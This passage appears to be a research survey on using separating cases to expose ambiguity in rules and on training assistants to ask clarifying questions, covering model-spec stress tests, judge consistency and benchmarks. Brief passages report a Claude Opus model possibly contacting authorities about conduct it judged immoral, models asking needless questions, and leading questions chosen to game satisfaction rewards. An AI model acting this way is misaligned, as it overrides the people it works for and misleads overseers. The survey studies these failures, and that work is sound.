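Direct ratings can fail because a rule's tone is a poor guide to how people will apply it. Nearly everyone would agree that "Pupils should dress sensibly for the weather" rules out sandals in the snow, even though it sounds vague. "Pupils may not wear political symbols" sounds definite, but people may disagree about whether it covers a national flag or a rainbow badge.

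Dong, Thorburn and colleagues built a set of 20 misleading policies around Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic. Ten sounded vague but led two opposing groups of simulated raters to the same verdicts, and ten sounded concrete but divided them. DELTA correctly ranked the ten that produced agreement as the least ambiguous. When a model rated the policies' ambiguity directly, it ranked them in nearly the reverse order. The researchers designed the set to expose this weakness in direct ratings, and they accept that someone could design another set that fools DELTA.

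They also tested whether vague wording helps people with different views agree, using public online discussions about ride-hailing in Taiwan and climate policy in Austria. Participants in these discussions voted on one another's statements. They measured a statement's broad support by its approval rate in whichever of two opposing groups liked it less, so a statement approved by 90% of one group and 20% of the other scored 20%. Across four discussions, more ambiguous statements did not attract broader support.

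In a British experiment, an AI system wrote statements meant to express a group's common ground. More ambiguous statements got fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more neutral or "slightly agree" ratings, while the share of people who disagreed hardly changed. Vagueness seems to have weakened support without winning over opponents. These are only correlations, and no human checked the ambiguity scores. But they give people writing a rule little reason to expect vague wording to bring supporters and opponents together.

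### Finding the disputed cases in a law

DELTA's cases are limited to those a model happens to generate. Vernie and Grabmair searched for disputed cases more systematically. They had nine language models turn ten provisions of EU law into decision trees, which join conditions with "and" and "or" and end in a verdict, such as whether a contract term is unfair. They then matched conditions that meant the same thing in different trees and, for each pair of trees, used a solver to list the combinations of conditions that led to opposite verdicts.

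Many of these combinations were variants of the same disagreement. Vernie and Grabmair grouped them by where the trees diverged and kept the simplest one from each group, up to 25 per provision. That left 148 cases, which a language model turned into short stories.

One story concerns Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, which prohibits certain practices. A company sells police forces a system that infers people's race from their faces. Four models' trees prohibit the system, four allow it, and the ninth has no matching branch. The disagreement is over an exception that mentions both "lawfully acquired biometric datasets" and "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Four models read it as exempting any use in law enforcement, and four read it as also requiring lawfully acquired data. The system is for the police but does not label or filter lawfully acquired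 data, so only the first reading allows it.

Legal commentators disagree about the same exception. The European Commission's guidelines treat law enforcement as one example of a single exception, while civil-society groups argue that the wording supports a narrower reading. The case exposes a real ambiguity in the law. A lawyer can't settle it the way the email user settled what to do with Ana's message, because that would take a court ruling or an amendment.

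Other cases reveal only that a model made a mistake, so the model's tree needs correcting rather than the law. In one, a gym manager improvises a contract clause that limits the gym's liability for injuries to €500, and the customer has no chance to change it. An EU directive protects consumers from unfair terms that they did not individually negotiate. It treats terms drafted in advance as not negotiated, and it requires a business that claims a term was negotiated to prove it. Kimi K2.5's tree required both a clause drafted in advance and a gym that couldn't prove negotiation, so it found the improvised clause fair. The trees from Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 required only one of the two and found it unfair. Vernie and Grabmair explain that Kimi was wrong because the rule about proof is a safeguard for the consumer, not an extra condition.

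For the same provision, Kimi and GLM-5.1 both treated drafting in advance as part of the definition of a term that was not negotiated, but the directive gives it only as a standard example. An error that both trees contain causes no disagreement, so the solver can't find it. To catch such errors, a reviewer could run the trees on cases that courts have already decided.

Apparent agreement can also mean that the solver had little to compare. When it could compare less than a fifth of two trees, they seemed equivalent 97% of the time. Among pairs with enough in common, only about half were equivalent. The models also received only the text of each provision, without the guidelines or court decisions that a lawyer would consult. Vernie and Grabmair did not test the stories on lawyers or check whether each one accurately described the solver's result. The story about the police system, for instance,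 mentions a medical purpose that is irrelevant to the disagreement and might distract a reader.

### Letting a community test its own rules

Online communities often use bots to welcome newcomers, answer questions or calm arguments. *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets members of a community on Discord, a chat platform, write a bot's instructions together. Each instruction specifies when the bot should act and how. For example, one group in the study told its bot to "detect angry or aggressive language" and respond like a cowboy calming a horse.

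Botender looks for trouble in an instruction as follows:

1. A language model finds a phrase that people could understand differently, such as "inappropriate language".
2. It writes a message that a member might post, choosing one that should expose the problem.
3. The bot replies to the message under the current instruction.
4. Another call to the model checks whether the reply really shows the problem.
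5. The system picks the five most thought-provoking cases and shows them to the members, who vote each reply up or down.

For the cowboy bot, a good test might be the message "I'm going to destroy you tonight" in a channel about games. Some members would read it as aggression and others would read it as a friendly boast. Botender runs similar searches for wording that is too narrow and for effects that could harm the community, such as discouraging newcomers. Botender's cases, like GATE's edge cases, are not always separating cases, but the members' votes show whether a case divides them.

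Kuo and colleagues first compared Botender's cases with ordinary test cases, which a model generated to be relevant but not provocative. Ninety people each looked at one of nine instructions and rated five cases of each kind. Botender's cases scored higher for revealing ways to improve the instruction (4.1 against 3.5 on average) and for showing replies on which people might disagree (3.9 against 3.2). Most participants also chose Botender's set as more revealing. These results are opinions, and the study didn't measure whether people who saw the cases wrote better instructions.

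The researchers then gave Botender to 31 people in six Discord communities for five days. The communities included friends, a research lab, a student organisation and fans of a band. Participants made 137 proposals, saved 800 cases and put 69 instructions into use. Botender had generated 95% of the saved cases. Of the edits to proposals, 59% responded to a specific case and 37% to a general concern.

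Some cases changed a group's decision. One community hesitated to approve a "gaslighting" bot after seeing how it dismissed people's feelings. Another had doubts about an instruction that mentioned religion, but approved it after seeing that the replies were respectful. Participants rated the cases 6.3 out of 7 for revealing possible improvements. They rated them 5.5 for bringing out differences of opinion, and one group, fans of a band, found little to disagree about.

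The trial had no comparison group. Botender also made people vote on at least one case before they could save an edit, which may have led them to rely on cases more. Only three to six people took part in each community, even in one with 429 members. By default, an instruction took effect after three votes in favour. That let each group act despite a disagreement, but three votes are weak evidence of what the other members of a large community want.

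### Rules for AI systems

Developers also write standing rules for their models, and other models often judge whether a response complies with them. To find weak points in these rules, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values (*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, 2025). In one, a user wants a paragraph for the board saying that moving to the cloud will "definitely" halve IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models answered each request, and a language model scored how strongly each answer favoured or opposed each value. The answers diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

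The models came from four companies that trained them differently, so they can diverge even when a rule is clear. The researchers therefore checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec, which is supposed to govern all five. They looked for requests on which all five answers failed the check or were hard to judge, because if very different answers all fail, perhaps no answer could satisfy the rules. Such requests made up 9.7% of those with the most disagreement among the five models and 0.7% of those with the least. Disagreement is thus a useful guide to where to look for problems, though about 90% of the most disputed requests lacked this sign of a faulty rule.

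Some of the problems were contradictions. For example, if a request might serve either research or harm, answering it could break a safety rule, while refusing could break the rule to assume good intentions. Others were ambiguities, which appeared when the three models judging compliance disagreed. The models agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

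In one of their disputes, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one with no false statements. The judge o3 accepted it because everything in it was correct, but Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out established theories sacrifices accuracy. This dispute would make a good question for OpenAI, which could decide whether its rule on accuracy forbids misleading omissions as well as false statements, and add the case to the Model Spec as an example.

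*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a routine for such repairs. Models from different companies apply the written rules to real conversations, because models from one family share biases. An AI tool then traces each disagreement to a section of the text and drafts a change for a person to review.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested 56 rules from an earlier constitution for Claude by having five models judge whether responses in real conversations complied with them. On 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. It helped to tell every model how to interpret the rule, for example narrowly by its words or broadly by its purpose. On the five most disputed rules, disagreement was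 at or near its highest without this guidance.

He and colleagues also had a model rewrite five rules until a judge applying twelve methods of interpretation gave nearly the same verdict under each. One rule said that a response must "discourage and oppose" torture and cruelty. The new version says that a response must not "promote or condone" them, and disagreement fell from 0.265 to 0.027, where 0 means full agreement. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning. But if a student asks for a neutral summary of how medieval courts used torture, a summary that doesn't condemn torture complies with the new rule and arguably violates the old one. Whoever wrote the rule should see this case before accepting the change.

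He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgments may still differ from what the rule's writers intended. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) found signs of this when models decided which requirements an automatic verifier could check. More detailed criteria, with worked examples, reduced the share of disputed decisions by 30.9 percentage points for the AI Act. They made no difference with operational rules for AI agents, where the share stayed at 33%. The paper concludes that the extra detail, where it works, "suppresses disagreement rather than resolving it".

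A model can also apply a rule differently when it sees the rule alongside others. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on a simplified version of the Model Spec with 57 rules. In one case, an assistant told a parent that melatonin is generally considered safe for a ten-year-old and advised trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke the rule on regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violation when it saw all 57. All six models were usually more lenient when they saw the whole set. Their verdicts on a set of rules contradicted their verdicts on the individual rules in roughly 10–30% of scenarios with two rules and 40–80% with all 57.

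Part of that increase could come from chance. If a model wrongly reports a violation 1% of the time and its errors are independent, 57 separate judgments will produce at least one false alarm in 44% of harmless scenarios (1 − 0.99⁵⁷). But accumulated false alarms would not explain why many individual rules also got more lenient verdicts within the set. An assistant that checks a rule should therefore try each case with the rule alone and with the full set. If the verdict changes, it can ask the people who wrote the rules whether they want the other rules to have that effect.

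### When to reword a rule and when to make a decision

People may disagree about a case because they read the rule differently or because they want different things. To find out which, an assistant can ask each person whether the rule allows the action and whether it should.

| | People agree on what should happen | People disagree on what should happen |
|---|---|---|
| **They agree on how the rule applies** | Keep the rule, or change it if it gives the wrong result | The wording is clear, and the dispute is about the policy |
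| **They disagree on how the rule applies** | Reword the rule to give the result they want | Decide what should happen, then write it into the rule |

Suppose the ten teachers disagree about whether the homework rule covers a student who quizzes herself, but all think she should be allowed to. Then the rule is badly worded, and the school can fix it by adding "Students may use AI to test their own knowledge."

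The essay outline is harder because some teachers think that planning an essay is the skill the homework is meant to teach, while others care only about the writing. The school can add "including outlines" or "except for outlines". Either version would bring the disagreement score for that case down to about 0, but half the teachers would still think the rule was wrong. The assistant can show them what each version would allow, but the school has to choose by a vote, a compromise or a decision by the head. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar limit for rules that require a model to be objective. They suggest that a truly neutral position may not exist on some ethical questions.

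The studies above don't separate these two kinds of disagreement well. DELTA's raters said how a policy applied but not what they wanted, while Botender's users voted on whether they liked a reply. People may also struggle to keep the two questions separate, since someone who dislikes a result has a motive to read the rule as forbidding it. One way to tell which kind of disagreement is present is to write a more precise version of the rule for each reading and show everyone all the versions. If people agree on how each version applies but still prefer different ones, the remaining dispute is about values.

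A rule's authors may decide to leave the point open, especially if the right answer will depend on circumstances they can't foresee. He and colleagues argue that this is safer in a legal system, where courts can review how officials interpret a law, than in an AI system with no comparable safeguard. *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI*, by Nadeem, He and colleagues, cites Anthropic's report that a Claude Opus model might try to contact the authorities about behaviour it considered "egregiously immoral". A rule to choose whatever is less risky for humanity could be read as supporting this, though its authors may never have considered such a case.

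An open rule for an AI system should therefore state who decides the cases it doesn't settle. For essay outlines, the school could write "Ask your teacher". An assistant helping with homework would then refer the student to the teacher instead of choosing a reading itself.

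## Training an assistant to use separating cases

Models seldom ask about an unclear instruction unless prompted to look for ambiguity. This may be partly because of how developers train them.

### Why rating single replies discourages questions

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it on people's preferences. Raters see a conversation with several possible replies and rank them, and the training makes the model more likely to write replies like those ranked highest. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this teaches models to guess, because a clarifying question helps only after the user has answered it, and raters rank the replies before that happens. Suppose one reply to the archiving instruction reports that the assistant has archived 40 emails under reading A, and another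 asks about Ana. A rater who takes the instruction to mean A will probably prefer the report, because the question looks like a delay.

Zhang and colleagues propose rating the conversation that follows instead. Each rater answers the question, sees the model's next reply, and judges whether the exchange produced the right result. Several raters with different intentions judge the same replies. If five of ten email users mean A, three mean B and two mean C, acting on A at once satisfies five. Asking about Ana first satisfies eight, because the assistant finds out who means B and acts on A for the rest. If a question and a direct answer satisfy equally many people, the direct answer ranks higher, which discourages needless questions.

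The researchers tried this with simulated users on general-knowledge questions that have several accepted answers, each representing a different user's intention. They first taught three models to write clarifying questions from examples. They then trained one version on scores from a reward model built from 3.8 million single-reply judgments, and another on the results of simulated conversations. The figures measure how well the final answers matched the ones users expected (F1, out of 100).

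| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Then single-reply scores | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Then conversation results | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

These versions asked a question every time. The method was less successful at teaching the models when to ask than what to ask. Another version could choose between asking and answering, but its choices were not much better than chance. With Llama 2, it scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 when the researchers picked at random which questions it should answer directly.

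### Learning from simulated conversations

Two other projects from 2024 trained models on simulated conversations. In *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024), one language model played users with different tastes, and GPT-4, which could see each user's description, wrote an ideal answer to each request. The model in training held ten conversations per request. The researchers kept the conversation that made the ideal answer most probable, trained the model on it, and repeated the process. After two rounds, the model's answers beat the original model's on 72% of tasks.

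Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Clarify*, trained a model on pairs of replies, one that asks a clarifying question and one that answers. If the model asks when it should answer, or answers when it should ask, its reply is marked as the rejected one in the pair. If it chooses correctly, a simulated user continues the conversation where necessary, and the reply is marked as preferred only if the final answer is good. After training on 50 conversations about financial tables, the model scored 57.2 on the answers it gave after asking, compared with 43.5 for a model trained to imitate the same conversations.

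*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea from questions to any reply. The method simulates the next few turns after each possible reply and scores the resulting conversation on task success, length, and a judge model's rating of how engaging it is. In a study with 201 participants who wrote documents with an AI assistant, the trained model increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4%, compared with the same model before training. The trained assistant did other things besides asking questions, such as suggesting content, so the study doesn't show how much the questions contributed.

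### Reinforcement learning in 2026

In reinforcement learning, a model has many conversations, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more common. One difficulty is working out which parts of a conversation led to its score. If an assistant asks the right question about Ana but then makes a mistake in the archiving script, scoring only the final result penalises the question along with the mistake.

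*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives credit to a question when the user's answer changes what the model does next. It compares the probability of the model's next action given the answer with the probability of the same action when the placeholder "No information found" replaces the answer. This outperformed comparable methods without the extra credit by 14% to 16%. The measure suits separating cases because the answer to one should always change the action under at least one reading. But an answer can change the next action without making it better, as with an answer about folder names.

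*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) describes CIGAsk, a method that checks whether the user's reply makes the *correct* final answer more probable. A frozen copy of the model makes this comparison, so the standard doesn't shift during training. A separate bonus governs when to ask. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one. The researchers removed each part in turn to see what it contributed on questions about financial tables.

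| Training reward | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer score (F1, 0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |
| Without the bonus for when to ask | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Without credit for useful answers | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| Final answer only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |

A model rewarded only for its final answer asked for clarification on fewer than one in ten ambiguous questions. The bonus raised that rate, but it requires training data in which someone has already labelled each request as clear or ambiguous.

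*When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) scores a model's questions against a checklist of the details missing from each request. Before the last turn, the model earns 1 for a question that covers the whole list and 0.8 for one that covers part of it. It loses 0.8 for a question that covers nothing on the list and 2 for answering too soon. A correct final answer earns another 1. If training adds up these rewards over a conversation, two partial questions earn 1.6 and one complete question earns 1, so the scheme could favour needlessly long conversations.

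*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) trained the small model Qwen3-8B to question a simulated user and recover between 1 and 15 details hidden from detailed descriptions of photographs. When the model could ask one question per hidden detail, training raised the share it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. When it could ask nothing, it recovered 13.6%, about the same as before training, so the improvement came from asking better questions.

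The researchers then had 76 people describe a photograph to the assistant, answer its questions for as long as they liked, and receive a generated image. People answered an average of 2.81 questions from the trained model and 4.90 from the untrained one. With the trained model, they finished sooner, in 440 seconds instead of 534, and received an image closer to the photograph. But the participants had the photograph in front of them throughout, and someone with an unclear instruction may have nothing as definite to consult. The baseline was also a small untrained model rather than a strong prompted one.

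None of these methods trains a model to show separating cases. The models ask ordinary questions, such as which year the user means. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* comes fairly close, since it trains a model to show several interpretations with their answers, but the model doesn't look for a situation that distinguishes them. *EDGEGEN* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) generates concrete edge cases from a company's rules, such as a customer who requests an exchange that the policy forbids. It uses these cases to train agents to follow the rules, but never shows the cases to the people who wrote the rules.

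An assistant may not learn to use separating cases on its own, either. M R and colleagues' model asked fewer yes-or-no questions after training. This makes sense when up to 15 details are missing and each question counts the same, because an open question can recover several details at once. An instruction with three readings calls for different questions, so the training tasks have to include such instructions.

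### A training recipe

The closest starting point is *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025). A simulated user is given the correct interpretation of a question, and the assistant can ask a clarifying question, give one answer, or give several. The assistant's reward is the accuracy of its final answer minus a penalty for each question it asks and each word of that answer. The recipe below combines the parts above and adapts this reward to separating cases, but no published experiment has tested it.

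1. Take an instruction with several readings, each written as a program that can decide what to do with any email.
2. Pick one reading at random, according to how often people mean it, and reveal it only to the simulated user.
3. Let the model either act or describe a case and ask what should happen.
4. If it asks, run the hidden reading on the case and return only the outcome, such as "archive".
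5. Repeat until the model acts.
6. Give a reward of 1 if the model acted on the hidden reading, and subtract a cost *c* for each question.

The training program checks the model's archiving rule by running it on a test mailbox. The mailbox must contain emails like Ana's and Ben's, or a rule based on the wrong reading could pass.

With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for A, B and C, guessing A earns 0.5 on average. If the model instead shows Ben's case and then, if necessary, Ana's, it always finds the right reading. As calculated earlier, this takes 1.5 questions on average, so it earns 1 − 1.5*c*. Asking is better when

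1 − 1.5*c* > 0.5, or *c* < 1/3.

An assistant that looks only one question ahead would stop asking questions at a lower penalty per question, *c* = 0.3, because showing Ben's case alone earns 0.8 − *c*. Rewarding the assistant for the whole conversation avoids this.

The probabilities in step 2 matter too. If the training program picked the three readings equally often, guessing would earn only 1/3, and the model would learn to ask whenever *c* was below 0.4. It would then ask real users too often when *c* was between 1/3 and 0.4.

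A single conversation can also be misleading. If asking a question carries a penalty of 0.1 and A is the hidden reading, guessing A scores 1 and asking about Ben scores 0.9, so the lucky guess looks better. Berant and colleagues avoid this by averaging over many conversations and interpretations before they choose which sequence of actions the model should imitate.

The same problem can arise in GRPO, the training algorithm behind most of the 2026 methods. It generates a group of conversations for one request and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose each group has a single hidden reading, and the model either guesses A or asks about Ben and then, if necessary, Ana. When the hidden reading is A, which is half the time, guessing scores 0.1 higher than asking. When it is B or C, asking scores 0.8 higher. Training should therefore strongly favor asking, but many versions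 of GRPO divide the scores by their spread within the group, which gives the small difference as much weight as the large one. The two differences then cancel, and the model learns nothing about whether to ask. One solution is to leave out the division, as M R and colleagues do. Another is to mix hidden readings within each group.

### Adding unequal stakes

A reward of 1 for the right reading and 0 for any other treats all mistakes alike. In the earlier loss table, confusing B with another reading lost 10 and confusing A with C lost 1. To include this, the training program can subtract the loss, divided by 10 to keep it between 0 and 1:

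reward = 1 − loss / 10 − *c* × number of questions.

The table compares the average rewards when each question costs 0.1.

| | All mistakes equal | Unequal losses |
|---|---|---|
| Act on A | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Show Ana's case, then act | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Show Ben's case, then Ana's if needed | 0.85 | 0.85 |

With equal stakes, the model should start with Ben's case and find the exact reading. With unequal stakes, it should show Ana's case and then act, because confusing A with C is too minor to justify another question. This second plan remains the best for any penalty per question between 0.04 and 0.3. Below that range the model should find the exact reading, and above it the model should act on A.

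M R and colleagues similarly weighted each missing detail by importance. But they trained with equal weights for simplicity, and their results ranked in the same order when scored with or without the importance weights. Equal weights would fail for separating cases, because the losses change which case the model should show.

The model also needs to know the stakes when it decides whether to ask. Berant and colleagues vary the penalties during training and state them in the prompt, so one model learns to ask when the penalty for a question is low and to guess when it is high. The model also adjusted correctly to penalties it had not seen in training. A developer could vary the losses in the same way, for instance by training on both "archive" and "delete" versions of the instruction.

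If the penalty is per question, the model can show Ana and Ben together and be penalized only once. That may be the best question when both cases are short, but the same incentive would lead a model to put ten cases into one message. In the photograph study, the trained model's questions were about 21 words longer than the untrained model's, and people's answers were about 17 words longer. The reward should therefore include a penalty for how much the user has to read and write, as CollabLLM's does. If adding Ben's case to a question about Ana increases the penalty by *d*, the combined question is better than showing Ben's case first only when *d* is less than 0.5*c*.

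### How the training can go wrong

The most obvious risk is that the model learns to ask about everything. Andukuri and colleagues found that a model trained only on good questions could forget how to answer, and they prevented this by also training it on its own earlier answers. On questions it had not trained on, Wu and colleagues' model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% before training, but its rate of needless clarifying questions on the clear ones also rose, from about 10% to 28%. To catch this, developers should measure the two rates separately. The recipe already penalizes a needless question by *c*, but the model can learn from that penalty only if many of the training instructions are clear.

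Training can also produce questions about trivial distinctions. This is likely if the model is rewarded simply for asking, or if the scoring program is too strict. If the program marks a result wrong because the emails are in a different order, the model will learn to ask about order. Developers can detect such questions by deleting the user's answer and checking whether the model's result is just as good without it. CIGAsk includes a version of this comparison in its reward. *Asking What Matters*, which trains a model to ask about software tasks, rewards questions about the kinds of information that best predict success.

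Leading questions are harder to notice. If the reward depends on user satisfaction, a model can score well by choosing cases that make its own guess look sensible, such as one where Ana sends only seasonal greetings. Fixing the hidden reading before the conversation removes that incentive, but it doesn't teach the model to word its questions neutrally. A simulated user that always follows the hidden reading answers a leading question as accurately as a neutral one.

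The training program can correct this by including some simulated users who tend to agree. In the earlier example, 30% of users who wanted to keep Ana's email still said yes to archiving it. With such users, a model that proposes archiving and then acts on the most likely reading will be right 64% of the time, compared with 80% if it asks a neutral question and gets accurate answers. Training then favors neutral questions. Developers can test for leading questions by changing details that no reading depends on and checking whether people's answers change. None of the training studies above measured this.

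Simulated users can also be too helpful. If one replies, "Archive it, because I meant clients I haven't written to", the model learns the intended reading whatever it asks, so it has no reason to construct a good case. Zhang and colleagues discard simulated replies that contain the final answer, and the recipe prevents the problem by returning only an outcome. A simulated user may also know things that a person wouldn't, so *Asking What Matters* rewards questions that users can realistically answer.

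If a model does worse with a different simulated user, that suggests it has adapted to the first one. Andukuri and colleagues and Kong and colleagues both switched simulated users, and their models still did well. *IntentRL* (2026) trains agents to clarify research requests, first with prepared dialogues and then with a simulator that reacts to the agent, so that the agent learns to handle varied replies. Making simulated users more realistic in one respect doesn't always help. M R and colleagues trained a second model with simulated users who could lose patience, and it did no better with impatient users than the model trained with patient ones.

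Finally, the habit may not carry over to new tasks. Li and colleagues trained CIGAsk separately for each kind of question, then tested the version trained on financial tables on two collections of general-knowledge questions. It asked for clarification on 5.6% of the questions in the first collection and 9.4% in the second. Li and colleagues see this as appropriate restraint, but Zhang and colleagues report that annotators found about 56% of the questions in the second collection ambiguous, so the model may have stopped detecting ambiguity outside finance.

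Training on varied tasks should help the assistant use separating cases on new tasks, and the choice of training method may also help. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, training by reinforcement learning generalized to unfamiliar data where training by imitating examples failed. A developer could train the assistant on mailboxes, calendars and expense rules, then test it on a quite different task, such as booking travel.

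### Training compared with prompting and tools

Instead of training a model, developers can prompt a capable one to list the readings, find a case that separates them and ask about it. Simple prompts have done badly in these studies. Wu and colleagues prompted an untrained model to be proactive, and one participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". People finished 15.6% faster with the trained model. Li and colleagues let Qwen2.5-7B decide when to ask, and it asked about 41% of clear questions but only 33% of ambiguous ones. Berant and colleagues found that prompted models didn't adjust properly to the stated costs, even when they reasoned first.

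These results are weak evidence about the best current models, because most of the prompted models were small or are now old. Larger models were already doing better in 2024. When Chen and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro ten examples, it chose correctly between asking and answering 91.9% of the time, compared with 91.8% for the model they trained on 50 examples. Gemini made worse use of the replies, and its answers after asking scored 49.7, compared with 57.2 for the trained model. In *Asking What Matters*, an 8-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5 at resolving software tasks after training, so a developer who already has a strong model may gain less from training.

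The prompts were also much simpler than the procedure for separating cases. With the right tools, an assistant can write each reading as a program, have a solver find a case where the programs give different results, and use a few lines of code to weigh the benefits of asking against the drawbacks. A developer can change how much the drawbacks count without retraining the assistant, and can see which readings it considered. However, the assistant may leave some readings out. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* found that neither repeated sampling nor different prompts reliably produced all the valid readings, and that only training did.

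Abichandani and colleagues used the same generated edge cases both to train small models and to improve the instructions and tools around them. For Gemma-4-e4b, each approach increased average progress on airline customer-service tasks by about 30%. They tested on only ten tasks, so this is weak evidence that the two approaches are equally good, but it suggests that a developer can get some of the benefit without training.

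A trained model is cheaper to run. The one in the photograph study used about half as many tokens per conversation as the untrained model, while a prompted procedure that samples many readings and scores many cases needs extra model calls every time. That saving could repay the cost of training an assistant that handles millions of instructions, but a prompt and a solver are more practical for one that checks a few important rules a week. A developer can also start with the prompt and solver and keep the conversations in which users confirmed the result. Those conversations would show which readings people mean and how often, which is information the training recipe requires.

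## Testing whether the behaviour works

Developers who train or prompt an assistant to show separating cases need to know whether this helps users and, if it doesn't, which step fails. They need to measure each step separately, because a wrongly archived email may mean that the assistant never asked, never thought of the right reading, chose a useless case or got a mistaken answer.

| Step | What to measure | How to check it |
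|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to ask | Missed questions and needless questions | Give the assistant pairs of instructions, only one of which calls for a question |
| Listing readings | How often the intended reading is a candidate | Compare each candidate with the intention on many test cases |
| Choosing a case | How often the readings lead to different actions | Run every reading on the case |
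| Getting an answer | How often the answer fits the user's intention | Compare it with an intention recorded earlier |
| Acting | How often the result matches the intention | Use new cases, including some on which the readings diverge |
| All steps | Time and effort | Count seconds, words read and written, and later corrections |

Suppose the assistant asks about 80% of the instructions that call for a question. The right reading is a candidate in 90% of those, the case separates it from its rivals in 90% of what remains, the user answers 90% of these correctly, and the assistant acts properly on 95% of the correct answers. The whole procedure then works for

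0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 55%

of the instructions. Asking every time it should would raise this to 69%, while perfect answers from users would raise it to only 62%. A lucky guess can still rescue some of the other instructions, which is why a test that looks only at final results can hide a broken step.

Agents can be about equally accurate in deciding whether to ask a question, yet make opposite mistakes. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave coding agents either a full description of a software problem or a summary with details removed. Even when the prompt strongly encouraged questions, Qwen 3 Coder never asked any, while Llama 3.1 70B asked needless questions on 93% of the full descriptions. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 50% and 52%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89%, asking needless questions on 3% of the full descriptions and failing to ask on 18% of the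 summaries. *CLEAT* (2026) likewise found that methods which ask about vague instructions equally often can differ substantially in how well they judge when a question is needed.

### What the benchmarks measure

Early benchmarks mostly tested whether a model could recognise ambiguity. *CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) contains about 12,000 queries in eight categories. One example is "When did he land on the moon?", which doesn't specify who "he" is. Models had to label each query as ambiguous or clear and, in a separate task, write a clarifying question. In these now dated results, Vicuna-13B, a small model of the time, labelled 50.6% of queries correctly without examples or step-by-step reasoning, about as well as random guessing.

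Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025), in *AmbiK*, wrote 1,000 pairs of instructions for a kitchen robot, each with a clear and an ambiguous version. In one pair, the clear version asks for coffee in "a ceramic mug" and the ambiguous one in "a mug", and the kitchen has both a ceramic mug and a glass one. In AmbiK, an ambiguous instruction doesn't always call for a question. The robot should always ask about personal preferences, which account for 42% of the pairs, but rarely about common sense, such as whether to wash the vegetables for a salad. The dataset includes a clarifying question for each pair, but Ivanova and colleagues didn't score the questions that the tested methods might ask.

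Coding benchmarks score questions, though often crudely. *HumanEvalComm* (2024) counts any reply without code as communication, so a refusal would count. It also uses a language model to judge whether the questions are good. Vijayvargiya and colleagues measured how far the user's answers changed a numerical representation of what the agent knew. Qwen 3 Coder and Claude Sonnet 4 scored almost the same, 0.179 and 0.171, but Qwen asked 6.0 questions on average and Claude 4.0. The measure ignores how important the information is, so an answer about folder names could score as well as one that prevents a serious mistake.

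In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) also measured speed. They removed or blurred details in 750 programming tasks and had a scripted user answer questions. GPT-5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing premises and needed an average of 1.5 turns for each one it recovered. Qwen2.5-Coder needed 2.4. Speed means little without the recovery rate, because the average leaves out premises that a model never recovers. A model that recovers one easy detail at once and misses everything else looks perfectly efficient.

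### Scores from 2026

In the newest benchmarks, agents have to discover what is missing while they work. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, prepared 300 database and software tasks with a total of 1,131 "blockers", such as a request to count "quick pit stops" that doesn't define "quick". Their main score, Ask-F1, combines precision, the share of questions that address a blocker, with recall, the share of blockers that the questions resolve:

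Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four of five blockers has a recall of 80%. If only four of the questions are relevant, its precision is 8% and its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Ask-F1 on database tasks, at 57.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best on software tasks, at 41.1%. The next table shows how often agents completed a task in at least one of three attempts, either with all the information supplied at the start or with a tool for asking questions.

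| | Databases, told everything | Databases, must ask | Software, told everything | Software, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
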